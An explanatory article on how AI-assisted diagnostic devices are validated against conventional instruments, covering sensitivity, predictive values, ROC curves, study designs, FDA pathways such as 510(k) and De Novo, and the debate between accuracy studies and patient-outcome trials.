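# Validating AI-assisted diagnostic devices against conventional instruments: AUC, age subgroups, control groups and small prospective studies

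## How a diagnostic device is tested

A diagnostic device, such as a stethoscope or blood pressure cuff, helps a clinician find out whether a patient has a particular disease. In an AI-assisted device, software trained on many earlier measurements does some of the interpreting. For example, a digital stethoscope records heart sounds and an algorithm estimates the chance of a faulty valve, or a watch shines light into the wrist and an algorithm checks for signs of high blood pressure.

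Makers usually support such a device with a validation study. Investigators test the device on a group of people, establish by some other means which of them have the disease, and count how often the device was right. Many then summarize the result as one number, the area under the ROC curve (AUC). Doctors, regulators and statisticians disagree about how much such a study can justify, and much of the disagreement is about whom the investigators tested and what they compared the device with.

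### The device, the old tool and the yardstick

Every accuracy study compares an index test, the device under study, with a reference standard, the method investigators rely on to determine who has the disease. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting such studies, defines the reference standard as the best available method and reserves "gold standard" for a method that makes no errors. Many studies also measure the accuracy of an existing test, called a comparator, against the same reference standard.

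A conventional instrument, meaning the established tool, can serve as the reference standard or as the comparator. The blood pressure cuff has been used as both. Apple (2025) used a cuff as the reference standard to validate the Apple Watch's hypertension alert. Participants measured their own blood pressure at home twice a day for 30 days, and anyone whose average reached 130 systolic or 80 diastolic counted as hypertensive. The watch alerted 241 of the 585 people who had hypertension by that measure and did not alert 1,179 of the 1,278 who did not. This design can show how closely the watch agrees with a home cuff, but not whether the watch is better, because every disagreement is counted as the watch's error.

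But a cuff reading in a doctor's office is also a test that can be wrong. Researchers have scored it against ambulatory monitoring, in which the patient wears a cuff that takes readings through the day and night. Physician's Weekly gives the pooled result of 15 studies with 11,309 participants: initial office screening caught 54% of the people with hypertension and cleared 90% of those without. Suppose investigators gave the same people a watch and an office reading and scored both against the ambulatory monitor. The office cuff would then be the comparator, the watch could beat it, and the study would answer "is the device better than the old tool?" (Setting Apple's 41% beside the 54% doesn't answer that question, since the patients and the reference standards were different.)

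In *Development and validation of AI-Enhanced auscultation for valvular heart disease screening*, McDonald, Gales and colleagues (2026) tested an algorithm on recordings from a digital stethoscope. The reference standard was echocardiography (an ultrasound scan of the heart), and the comparator was general practitioners listening to the same recordings. Among 263 test patients, the algorithm detected 72% of those with significant valve disease and correctly cleared 82% of those without it. The doctors' majority verdict detected 62% and cleared 64%. The comparison was slightly unusual because the doctors heard the recordings through headphones and never examined a patient with their own stethoscopes.

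Engineers face the same choice of reference standard earlier, when they train the software. Several older algorithms learned to predict whether a cardiologist would hear a murmur. McDonald and colleagues argue that an algorithm trained this way is unlikely to outperform the expert it imitates, and they trained theirs on ultrasound results instead.

### The two-by-two table

In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease according to the reference standard. All 1,000 also have the index test, which comes out positive or negative.

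| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device positive | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Device negative | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Most studies report two measures, each calculated from one column of the table. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the device flags, here 160 of 200, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears, here 720 of 800, or 90%.

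A patient who has just been tested knows her result (the row) but not whether she has the disease (the column). Of the 240 people who tested positive, 160 have the disease, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is 67%. Of the 760 who tested negative, 720 are free of the disease, so the negative predictive value is 95%.

Now move the device from a specialist clinic to a general screening programme where only 20 people in 1,000 have the disease, and hold sensitivity and specificity where they were. The device catches 16 of the 20. It also flags 98 of the 980 healthy people, because 10% of a much larger group is a much larger number. So there are 114 positive results, only 16 of them correct, and the PPV has dropped from 67% to 14%. The negative predictive value has gone up, to 99.5% (882 of 886). In general,

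PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)],

where prevalence is the share of the tested group who have the disease.

Researchers at the universities of Utah and Pennsylvania did this calculation for the Apple Watch, using a national health survey to estimate how common undiagnosed hypertension is at different ages. *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch's Ability to Detect Undiagnosed High Blood Pressure* (University of Utah Health, 2026) reports that an alert raises the probability of hypertension from 14% to 47% in adults under 30, and from 45% to 81% in those aged 60 and over. Combining those starting rates with Apple's 41.2% sensitivity and 92.3% specificity gives the same 47% and 81%. The absence of an alert is less reassuring for the older group, because it lowers their probability only to 34%, compared with 10% for the younger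 group. Across the whole eligible population, about 69% of people who get an alert have hypertension, according to MedTech Dive.

The figures above assume that sensitivity and specificity are fixed, which is a simplification. Bossuyt and colleagues warn that both depend on how patients present and which tests they have already had. Apple found lower sensitivity and higher specificity in people under 60, so the true figures for the two age groups probably differ somewhat from those above.

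The table's columns are also meant to show who really has the disease, but sometimes they come from an older instrument that is not accepted as a reference standard. For those cases, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, recommends different terms. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) keeps the arithmetic but renames the results "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement", and rules out predictive values, because two tests can agree and both be wrong. In the FDA's worked example of 220 people, a new test and an old one agree on 211, but both are wrong about 7 of those.

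A study that compares two tests needs more than one two-by-two table. *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices* (Chen, Lu and Simonetti, 2023), written by FDA statisticians, advises running both tests on the same patients, since otherwise one test may get the easier cases. The full results of such a paired study fit in a two-by-four table, which cross-tabulates the two tests' results separately for patients with and without the disease. It shows how often each test detected cases the other missed. *Reporting of test comparisons in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Vali, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 100 comparative studies, 90 of them paired, and found the numbers for this table in only nine.

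### From signal to score to yes or no

The two-by-two table requires each result to be positive or negative, but a machine-learning device first calculates a score from a signal.

According to Apple, the optical sensor in its watch records 60 seconds of the pulse wave at the wrist about every two hours. The watch keeps a recording only if its motion sensor indicates that the wearer was sitting still. A neural network, trained on unlabelled recordings without any blood pressure data, reduces each recording to a set of features. Other models, trained on data from people with home cuff readings, turn the features into a risk score. The software drops scores from sleep, averages the rest over 30 days and notifies the wearer if the average is at or above a threshold.

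People choose the threshold, and a lower one detects more disease but raises more false alarms. Apple chose its threshold from the development data, before the validation study, and prioritized high specificity, which partly explains why the watch misses 59% of people with hypertension. McDonald and colleagues chose theirs, a score of 0.675, retrospectively. This calls for some caution, because a threshold chosen after the fact can look better than it will in the next group of patients. Bossuyt and colleagues ask authors to report whether they chose their threshold in advance or retrospectively.

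A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a device's sensitivity, on the vertical axis, against its false positive rate, on the horizontal axis, at every possible threshold. The false positive rate is the share of healthy people the device flags, or one minus specificity. For example, three patients with the disease might score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three without it 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With the threshold above 0.9, the device flags nobody, so the curve starts in the bottom left corner. At 0.9 the device flags one of the three diseased patients, and the curve rises a third of the way up. At 0.7 it rises another third. At 0.6 the device flags its first healthy person, and the curve moves a third of the way to the right. At 0.4 the device flags the last diseased patient, and the curve reaches the top. Below that, only healthy people are left to flag, so the curve runs along the top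 edge to the right-hand corner, where the device flags everybody.

The AUC is the area under that curve as a fraction of the square. It is 1 if every diseased patient scores higher than every healthy one, about 0.5 if the scores are random, and 8/9, or 0.89, for these six patients. McDonald and colleagues report an AUC of 0.83 for their algorithm. Their 72% sensitivity and 82% specificity are one point on the curve, and the device operates at only one point when it tests a patient.

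### Kinds of study

Two studies can report the same AUC and deserve very different amounts of trust, depending on how the investigators came by their patients.

Bossuyt and colleagues define a prospective study as one in which the investigators plan the data collection before anyone has the index test and the reference standard. In a retrospective study, they plan it afterwards and use existing results, for instance by running a new algorithm over a hospital's old X-rays. Chen and colleagues also describe a hybrid for when a prospective study isn't feasible, in which the investigators use existing data but fix their sampling plan before they look at it. In the university news release *Almost half of FDA-approved AI medical devices…*, Daniels (2024) reported on an analysis of 521 FDA authorisations of AI devices. The researchers found retrospective validation for 144, prospective validation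 for 148 (including 22 randomised trials), and no published clinical validation data for 226.

Studies also differ in how they recruit participants. With consecutive enrolment, investigators include every patient who arrives and would ordinarily have had the test, including the doubtful cases. In a case-control design, they select people already known to have or not have the disease, which is quicker and cheaper but tends to make the device look more accurate than it is. Some studies enrol whoever is easiest to recruit. Readers often can't tell which method a study used. Of the 100 studies that Vali and colleagues examined, 62 did not report whether the investigators had sampled patients consecutively or at random.

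"Prospective" describes only when the investigators collected the data, so a prospective study can still be tiny or full of unusual patients. *Artificial-intelligence-enabled digital stethoscope improves point-of-care screening…* (2026), a prospective study of 357 people, found that the AI-assisted stethoscope had a sensitivity of 92.3%, against 46.2% for ordinary listening. The AI found 12 cases and ordinary listening found 6, so at those sensitivities only 13 people had the disease. McDonald and colleagues also allocated new patients to their test set prospectively. In their study, 45% of patients had significant valve disease because they deliberately recruited from hospitals, including valve clinics. They say this does not represent a UK screening population. Recruiting more people in the same way would not have fixed this. Extra patients narrow the confidence interval, the range of values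 compatible with the data, but according to the FDA guidance, they don't reduce bias.

For a device that learns from data, it also matters whether the test data were used to build it. Internal validation estimates performance from the data used to build the algorithm, typically by repeatedly training on part of it and testing on the rest. External validation tests the finished device on patients from places or periods not used in building it. Chen and colleagues regard internal validation as only a starting point, and add that randomly splitting one database into training and test sets can also overstate performance, because the test patients resemble the training patients too closely.

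By that standard, McDonald and colleagues' test set falls in between. They kept it from the AI team until the design was final, which is a real safeguard, but the patients came through the same recruitment that supplied the training set. Apple went further by locking its algorithm and then running a separate study with 2,229 participants, of whom 1,863 supplied enough usable data for the main analysis. The term "validation set" can be misleading because engineers also use it for data they consult while still building the model, and Apple's development data included a set of that kind. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds 18 new or modified items to the older checklist and calls for a description of the datasets and of how the algorithm was evaluated.

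All the studies described so far, apart from those 22 trials, measure accuracy. Each participant has both the index test and the reference standard, and the investigators count the index test's right and wrong answers. Participants' treatment need not change. In a randomised trial, investigators randomly assign patients to care that uses the device or to usual care, then compare the two groups. They can count correct diagnoses, but they can also count strokes, hospital admissions or deaths, which they could not attribute to the device in an accuracy study.

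## The case for accepting accuracy studies as grounds for use

Supporters of accuracy studies agree that a test is worth having only if patients end up better off. But they argue that, for many diseases, expensive trials by other researchers have already shown that treatment helps, so the maker of a new device only has to show that it finds the people who need treating. Researchers who assess health technologies call this "linked evidence" because it joins a study of the test to separate studies of the treatment.

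### The linked-evidence argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Treatment improves outcomes for people whom the accepted test identifies as having the disease.
2. The device finds the same kind of patient as the accepted test, misses no more of them and raises no more false alarms.
3. Doctors and patients act on the device's result as they would on the accepted test's.
4. Therefore people tested with the device will do at least as well as people tested the old way, and nobody needs a new trial to find that out.

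In *When Is Measuring Sensitivity and Specificity Sufficient To Evaluate a Diagnostic Test, and When Do We Need Randomized Trials?*, Lord, Irwig and Simes (2006) accept accuracy studies as sufficient if a new test detects the same cases as the old one and is safer, cheaper or more specific. A more sensitive test is harder to justify on accuracy alone, because it also detects people whom the old test would have missed and who therefore never entered the treatment trials. Their disease may be milder, and treatment may help them less. For such a test, Lord and colleagues want evidence that the extra cases resemble the old ones, or that treatment works across the whole range of severity. Without that evidence, they want a randomised trial.

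Manufacturers can therefore need less evidence for a device that only matches the old instrument than for one that beats it. For example, the main trials of valve replacement enrolled mostly people with symptoms and severe narrowing of the aortic valve. A doctor who screens everyone over 65 with a better, AI-assisted stethoscope will also find moderate disease in people who feel well, and the trial results don't automatically apply to them.

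Two tests with equal sensitivity may also detect different patients. If each detects 80 of the same 100 people with a disease, as few as 60 people may test positive on both. Only the full results of a paired study would show how many do.

The comparison also has to account for the threshold. CMS's *MEDCAC Meeting*, a document for advisers to the US agency that runs Medicare, therefore defines a more accurate test as one with higher sensitivity at a given specificity.

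A hypothetical example shows how much the argument depends on each premise. Of 1,000 people tested, 100 have the disease, and treatment lowers their risk of a bad outcome from 20% to 15%.

| | Diseased people treated | Bad outcomes prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted test, 70% sensitivity, all followed up | 70 | 3.5 |
| Device, 80% sensitivity, all followed up | 80 | 4.0 |
| Same device, treatment half as effective in the extra ten | 80 | 3.75 |
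| Same device, only half of those flagged followed up | 40 | 2.0 |

An accuracy study supplies the sensitivity and nothing else in this table. Ten extra points of sensitivity prevent half a bad outcome per 1,000 people, and poor follow-up wipes that out several times over. So the third premise, which sounds like a formality, can matter more than the accuracy of the device. (Some trials have tested it directly, with mixed results.)

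The first two premises are easiest to defend when the device is used before the accepted test rather than in place of it. Someone whose watch warns of hypertension still needs cuff readings before a doctor prescribes anything, so the people who are treated have been diagnosed by the method the treatment trials used. But this doesn't support the third premise, because the wearer can ignore the warning.

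### The IDx-DR trial

The accuracy study *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) comes close to meeting all these conditions. It tested IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the blood vessels of the eye that can lead to blindness. The software gives a result without a doctor reading the images.

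The investigators enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at primary care clinics, where they meant the device to be used. Clinic staff took the photographs after standardised training. For the reference standard, certified photographers took a wider set of images and a cross-sectional scan of each retina, and an independent reading centre in Wisconsin graded them. In advance, the investigators set targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity for retinopathy that was more than mild.

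The device achieved 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, and produced a usable result for 96.1% of participants. Because only 198 participants had more than mild disease, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be slightly below the target. The investigators also recruited some people with poorly controlled blood sugar to obtain enough cases, and corrected the estimates for this.

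The accuracy results for IDx-DR are unusually well linked to treatment. The reading centre graded the images on a severity scale from the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study, a large trial of laser treatment. Investigators in both studies therefore defined disease in the same way, and a reader can look up what treatment achieved at each grade. But many patients at the lowest grade that IDx-DR flags need closer monitoring, not immediate laser treatment. The benefit to them depends on whether they see an eye specialist, which the accuracy study did not measure.

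### Trial size, software updates and delay

The practical case against demanding outcome trials begins with their size. Suppose 2% of the people in a screening trial would have a stroke within five years. One in five has the undiagnosed disease, and these people suffer 60% of the strokes. The device leads to treatment for half of them, and treatment prevents a third of their strokes. Overall, the stroke rate falls from 2% to 1.8%. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each arm is

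n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two stroke rates and 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. It gives about 73,000 people per arm, followed for five years. By contrast, an accuracy study can estimate a sensitivity of 87% to within five points either way with about 174 diseased people, or 870 participants if one in five has the disease.

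The difference in size between accuracy studies and outcome trials is greatest for rare outcomes such as strokes. A trial that counted new diagnoses or treatments started could be far smaller and would still test whether anyone acts on the device's result.

Software also changes faster than trials can be completed, so a five-year trial may evaluate a version that nobody still uses. The FDA finalised its guidance on "predetermined change control plans" in August 2025 (Yoo, 2025, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*). In such a plan, a manufacturer describes future software changes and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time. Accuracy testing suits this arrangement because engineers can run a new version on stored recordings in days. But if they keep testing on the same recordings, they will gradually fit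 the software to them.

Supporters also point to the patients waiting for these devices. Many people with diabetes miss their yearly eye examination, and for them the alternative to IDx-DR is often no examination. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, warned that poorly calibrated rules could delay access to beneficial tools. The Chamber represents device manufacturers, among others, though it said that rules could be badly calibrated "in either direction". The FDA also cited access in an order in the Federal Register (2026) on a type of radiology software, saying it expected its decision to "enhance patients' access to beneficial innovative devices, in part by reducing regulatory burdens".

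The harm done by a delay depends on the premises already in dispute. If a device prevents four bad outcomes per 1,000 people tested, as in the second row of the table, a delay that leaves a million people untested results in 4,000 more bad outcomes. If hardly anyone follows up the alerts, the delay does almost no harm.

### What the FDA asks for

Most AI-assisted diagnostic devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale (the predicate), which need not contain AI. Under FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), an AI-enabled device can be equivalent to a non-AI device with the same intended use if, among other things, it raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

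The De Novo route is for low- and moderate-risk devices that have no suitable predicate. The FDA weighs the device's benefits and risks and, if it grants the request, creates a new category, usually with "special controls" that later devices of that type must also meet. Those later devices can use the 510(k) route, with the first one as their predicate. The FDA granted the De Novo request for IDx-DR in 2018.

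Neither route normally requires a trial that counts patient outcomes. In the draft guidance, the FDA includes outcome studies among the kinds of evidence a manufacturer might submit, but writes that for an AI-enabled diagnostic device "the key performance assessment is its diagnostic accuracy". This is close to an official endorsement of linked evidence, although the agency sets a number of conditions on how manufacturers measure accuracy:

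- They should fix the protocol and statistical analysis before validation begins, even when the data already exist.
- Whoever determines the reference standard should not know the device's result, and whoever uses the device should not know the reference result. The developers should not see the test data.
- They should test the device and a comparator on the same patients or data. The comparator can be a clinician, a validated device or standard care.
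- They should report confidence intervals. For example, they can check whether the lower limit exceeds a goal set in advance. A point estimate alone is generally not acceptable for the main analysis.
- They should examine results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, clinical site and equipment, among other factors. A subgroup needs enough patients for a statistically powered analysis only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about it.

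The FDA also warns about software that rejects poor-quality recordings. In its example, two skin-disease apps use the same diagnostic model, but one discards more photographs. That app may appear more accurate because some of the discarded images were difficult cases, not bad photographs. The agency suggests recalculating the results as if the device had got every rejected case wrong. A device that catches 81 of 90 diseased patients has a sensitivity of 90%, but if it rejected another ten, its worst-case sensitivity is 81%. The same check would be useful for the Apple Watch study, whose main analysis left out 366 of the 2,229 participants.

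The main evidence for software that helps doctors interpret medical images is typically a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the software. This tests part of the third premise, namely whether doctors make good use of the output, but it can't show whether their patients then get treatment.

The guidance is still a draft, which the FDA issued for comment in January 2025 and marked "Not for implementation". Even a final version would be non-binding. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it is among the agency's top guidance priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, told MedTech Dive that manufacturers should validate AI algorithms in the population that will use them. The IDx-DR investigators met that condition by going to primary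 care clinics.

Defenders of early authorisation often propose monitoring devices after they go on sale. The FDA agrees that performance can deteriorate as patients and equipment change, and that testing before sale may not control every risk. Yet it generally doesn't require a performance monitoring plan in a 510(k) submission unless the special controls for that type of device require one. So patients cannot assume that someone is still checking a device's accuracy after it passes its validation study.

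### Software that flags possible heart disease

A recent classification shows how the FDA can narrow a device's purpose to fit accuracy evidence. FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), a list of updates from the device centre, includes a September 10, 2026 entry for an order classifying "cardiovascular machine learning-based notification software". The first such device, Viz HCM, analyses an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. The order wrote into the regulations the FDA's August 2023 decision to grant the device's De Novo request.

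According to Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.2380*, doctors are to use Viz HCM alongside standard care, and not to rule the disease out. The definition of its device category, reproduced in RegDataLab's *QXO*, describes software that suggests how likely a single condition is, as a basis for further testing, and "is not intended to provide diagnostic quality output". A second device, EchoNext, obtained 510(k) clearance in this category in June 2026. FDA's *Product Classification* database has a similar entry for software that flags possible coronary artery disease, and the FDA uses nearly the same words for aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the aortic valve.

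These limits make the linked-evidence argument easier to defend. A flagged patient goes on to have the accepted test, which determines whether she gets treatment. A patient whom the software misses is no worse off than before, provided her doctor doesn't take the lack of an alert as reassurance. Doctors may well do this, and a study that only compares outputs with a reference standard would not detect it.

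In 2026 the FDA also rejected a petition to exempt certain radiology detection and diagnosis software from part of the 510(k) premarket review requirements, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

### Generative AI devices

A conventional accuracy study is designed for a device that gives a limited set of answers, such as "disease" or "no disease", which investigators can enter in a table. The output of generative AI, which produces new text or images, is harder to tabulate. A chatbot might name the right disease but give the wrong level of urgency, or answer differently when a patient rephrases the question.

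In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, to gather views on how to assess such devices. The FDA describes combining benchmarking, meaning tests outside the clinic, with clinical confirmation before a device reaches patients. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, calls the proposal a competency-based approach. This resembles how examiners assess doctors, who must demonstrate a range of skills rather than a single sensitivity and specificity.

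The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) finds no sign that the FDA wants a separate standard of evidence for these devices, but some openness to moving part of the checking to after a device goes on sale. The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale if manufacturers monitored their devices closely afterwards. That would go further than the linked-evidence argument, which still requires good accuracy data before use.

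So far the FDA has only raised the question. It states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. The paper drew more than 500 comments, which gave conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

### Small early studies and reporting rules

Few developers can start with a study of 900 patients. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) argue for starting with smaller studies in DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for the first studies in which clinicians use an AI system on real patients. They place these studies between laboratory testing and large trials, much as early drug trials come before large ones.

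Developers can't learn from stored data whether clinicians will understand an output, trust it too much or ignore it. A small study lets them find such problems, and any harm to patients, while few people are exposed. They can then correct the system and plan a larger trial before spending money on one. DECIDE-AI therefore recommends reporting who the users were and how they were trained, how the system fitted into clinical work, any changes made during the study, and errors and safety problems.

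This is a good argument for running small studies, but not for selling a device based on one, because Vasey and colleagues justify the early study largely by the larger evaluation that should follow.

STARD-AI, by Sounderajah and colleagues, is the guideline for studies of accuracy itself. Its 40 items include where the data came from, how the investigators prepared and labelled the data, and how they split the data between training and testing. Authors should also address bias and fairness, including whether performance differs between groups of patients. STARD-AI sets no minimum sensitivity or sample size, so a weak study can comply with every item. But a reader who wants to rely on linked evidence needs the details it covers to judge whether the device found the same kind of patient as the accepted test.

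## The case for requiring patient outcomes and local evidence

Other researchers think linked evidence relies on too many assumptions. They agree that a device must be accurate, but they also want proof that patients end up healthier and that the device works in the hospital that plans to use it.

### From a correct result to a healthier patient

An accurate diagnostic device helps a patient only if a clinic uses it, the doctor believes the result, a confirming test follows, treatment starts, and the treatment helps.

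The losses at each step multiply. In the earlier example, a device with 80% sensitivity prevented 4 bad outcomes among 100 diseased people when all of them had the test and everyone it flagged was followed up. If clinics test only 80% of these people, doctors believe 80% of the alerts, 80% of those patients have the confirming test, and 80% of those start treatment, only 33 of the 100 get treatment. The device then prevents 1.6 bad outcomes, compared with 2.0 if its sensitivity were perfect. Raising the rate at any one of the other four steps to 100% would help as much as perfect sensitivity.

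*Assessing the value of diagnostic tests* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Hyde and colleagues, 2012) describes trials in which one of these steps failed. In one, PET scans identified lung cancer patients whose disease had spread too far for surgery to cure, but the scans did not reduce the share of patients who had their chests opened, because surgeons preferred to confirm the findings by operating. In another, adding a PCR test for the cause of chest infections did not lead to earlier treatment, because doctors waited for the slower bacterial results. Neither test used AI, but an accuracy study of an AI device would miss the same kind of problem.

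A more accurate test sometimes leads to better treatment and better outcomes. When doctors used a more accurate method of looking inside the bladder, they found and treated more early cancers, and fewer came back. A test can also help without being more accurate. Patients who caught pneumonia on a ventilator needed it for fewer days when doctors used a rapid test and learned 2.8 days sooner which antibiotics would work. Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks argue in *Test-treatment RCTs* that tests affect health through three routes besides accuracy. An outcome trial can therefore reveal benefits that an accuracy study would miss.

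### Harms that accuracy studies don't count

Overdiagnosis means correctly finding a disease that would never have harmed the patient. An overdiagnosed patient counts in the device's favour as a true positive in the two-by-two table, even though she gets the side effects of treatment and no benefit. The risk grows as devices become more sensitive and pick up milder cases.

The table includes false positives but not their consequences. In the earlier screening example, the device flagged 98 healthy people to find 16 with the disease. That may be acceptable if the next step is a blood pressure reading, but it is much harder to justify if the next step is inserting a catheter into the heart.

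False reassurance is also hard to see in an accuracy study, because the study counts every missed case equally. Someone who was about to see a doctor about her breathlessness but stays home because the device found nothing is worse off than if she had never used it.

Even an accurate finding can harm patients by changing how they think about their health. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues cite a trial in which people with low back pain reported more pain and poorer health after an X-ray than after an ordinary consultation. The researchers suggest that patients may have blamed their pain on harmless abnormalities seen on the X-ray.

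### How many devices have outcome evidence

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence on every AI-enabled device that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. They searched PubMed for device and manufacturer names alongside words such as "mortality" and "readmission". They also extracted trial registration numbers from the FDA's public summaries and looked for papers that cited those numbers.

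Of the 1,357 devices, 34 (2.5%) were linked to registered prospective trials. Twelve had posted results and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three (0.2%) had a trial whose main endpoint was a patient-centred outcome, such as death, stroke, hospital readmission or quality of life. Another 28 trials mainly measured accuracy or another stand-in for health, and three measured processes such as workflow. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials.

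The search could have missed many trials. Manufacturers prepare the FDA summaries when they apply for authorisation, so the summaries would usually omit trials that began later. The researchers couldn't open every summary, didn't systematically look for unregistered studies, and had no access to companies' unpublished data. The trials they found are also likely to focus on measuring accuracy, since the FDA mainly asks for that. The researchers describe the 34 trials as prospective, but class four of them as retrospective in their breakdown.

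A missing trial record doesn't show that a device fails. ASCO AI in Oncology's *FDA-Cleared AI Faces an Evidence Gap* (2026) makes this point about the review, and Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that the FDA has monitoring data that the public can't see. A supporter of linked evidence could accept these numbers and still argue that most of the devices never needed an outcome trial. That argument requires showing that the links hold for each device, and the review found little public evidence that could show this.

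Earlier counts also found little prospective testing, though the amounts differ. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices*, summarise their 2021 analysis of 130 devices, which found that 126 had only retrospective studies and that none of the 54 high-risk devices had a prospective one. Chouffani El Fassi, Henderson and colleagues (2024) produced the count of 521 devices that Daniels reported. A third group published its count in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*.

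| Count | Period of authorisation | Devices | With prospective evidence | With a randomised trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 2015–2020 | 130 | 4 | not given |
| Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues | 1995–2022 | 521 | 148 | 22 |
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting* | 1995–2023 | 691 | 53 | 6 |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | to December 2025 | 1,357 | 34 with a registered trial | not given |

The counts of prospectively tested devices fell from 148 to 53 to 34 because the researchers were counting different things. The actual number can't have fallen, since the FDA's list is cumulative. Chouffani El Fassi told MedTech Dive that his team would call it a prospective study if a doctor tried an AI-assisted ultrasound probe on a patient and rated its usefulness from 1 to 5. Abulibdeh and colleagues counted only registered trials. So none of these figures is a reliable estimate of how many devices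 companies have tested properly, and comparing them doesn't show whether testing has improved.

*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that devices authorised without clinical validation are 2.8 times more likely to be recalled. This is only an association, and a recall doesn't necessarily mean that a patient was harmed.

### Why each hospital should check

A device's accuracy depends partly on where people use it. Wu and colleagues showed this with software that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. They trained the same type of model separately at three US hospital centres, then tested each version at all three. Accuracy dropped substantially when they tested a model at a different hospital. The accuracy gap between white and Black patients also changed. At the Boston hospital, the model trained there had an AUC 0.024 higher for white patients than for Black patients. For the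 two models trained elsewhere, the gaps were 0.043 and 0.109.

Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in patients, but equipment, technicians' habits and image formats can also vary between hospitals. The problem is not limited to X-rays. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a review of deep-learning studies in which most models did worse on outside data. In almost a quarter of the studies, performance fell by more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Abulibdeh and colleagues give the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which more than half of US hospitals had installed. When outside researchers tested it, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while generating alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

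This is why there are calls for local validation, in which a hospital tests the device on its own patients. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* sets out three stages. The hospital first runs the software on its past records. It then runs the software "silently" on current patients, without letting the results influence their care. This can reveal faults that don't show up in tests on old records, such as a measurement that reaches the software too late to be useful. In the final stage, doctors see the output for the first time, and the hospital measures what difference it makes.

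Devices have to be checked continually because patients, equipment and treatments change. *From bedside to bench* states that no tool can ever be considered "fully validated". But monitoring becomes harder once doctors act on a device's output. If an alert predicts that a patient will deteriorate and prompt treatment prevents it, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records.

Small hospitals have too few cases to measure a device's accuracy precisely. With 50 diseased patients and a measured sensitivity of 87%, the 95% confidence interval extends about nine percentage points either way. If 2% of patients have the disease, finding those 50 means giving the reference standard to about 2,500 people. A study of that size would reveal a device that had stopped working, but not one whose sensitivity was five points lower than advertised. Hospitals with similar patients and equipment could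 estimate sensitivity more precisely by pooling their results.

A buyer can at least start by questioning the vendor. Cajas Ordóñez, who co-wrote the 2026 review, suggested in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* that practices ask what the trial's registration number and primary endpoint are, whether its patients resembled the practice's own, and whom it excluded.

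### Head-to-head studies of competing products

A hospital also has to choose between products, and manufacturers' separate studies are a poor guide because their patients differ. In 2021, Lee and colleagues tested seven algorithms for diabetic retinopathy on the same images, which came from 23,724 US veterans, according to Retinal Physician. Sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9%. The results were worse than the companies had reported from their own tests, but the companies had asked for anonymity, so buyers couldn't tell which products to avoid.

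In *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices*, Cleland, Tufail and colleagues (2025) call for making such studies routine and naming the products. Researchers would define the intended use and set a performance standard in advance. They would then invite the makers of all suitable authorised products and test the products on a large, representative dataset that none of the makers has used for development. A company could take part only if it agreed to have its results published under its own name. The researchers would also publish the list of invited companies, so that readers could see which ones refused, and repeat the comparison as new versions appear.

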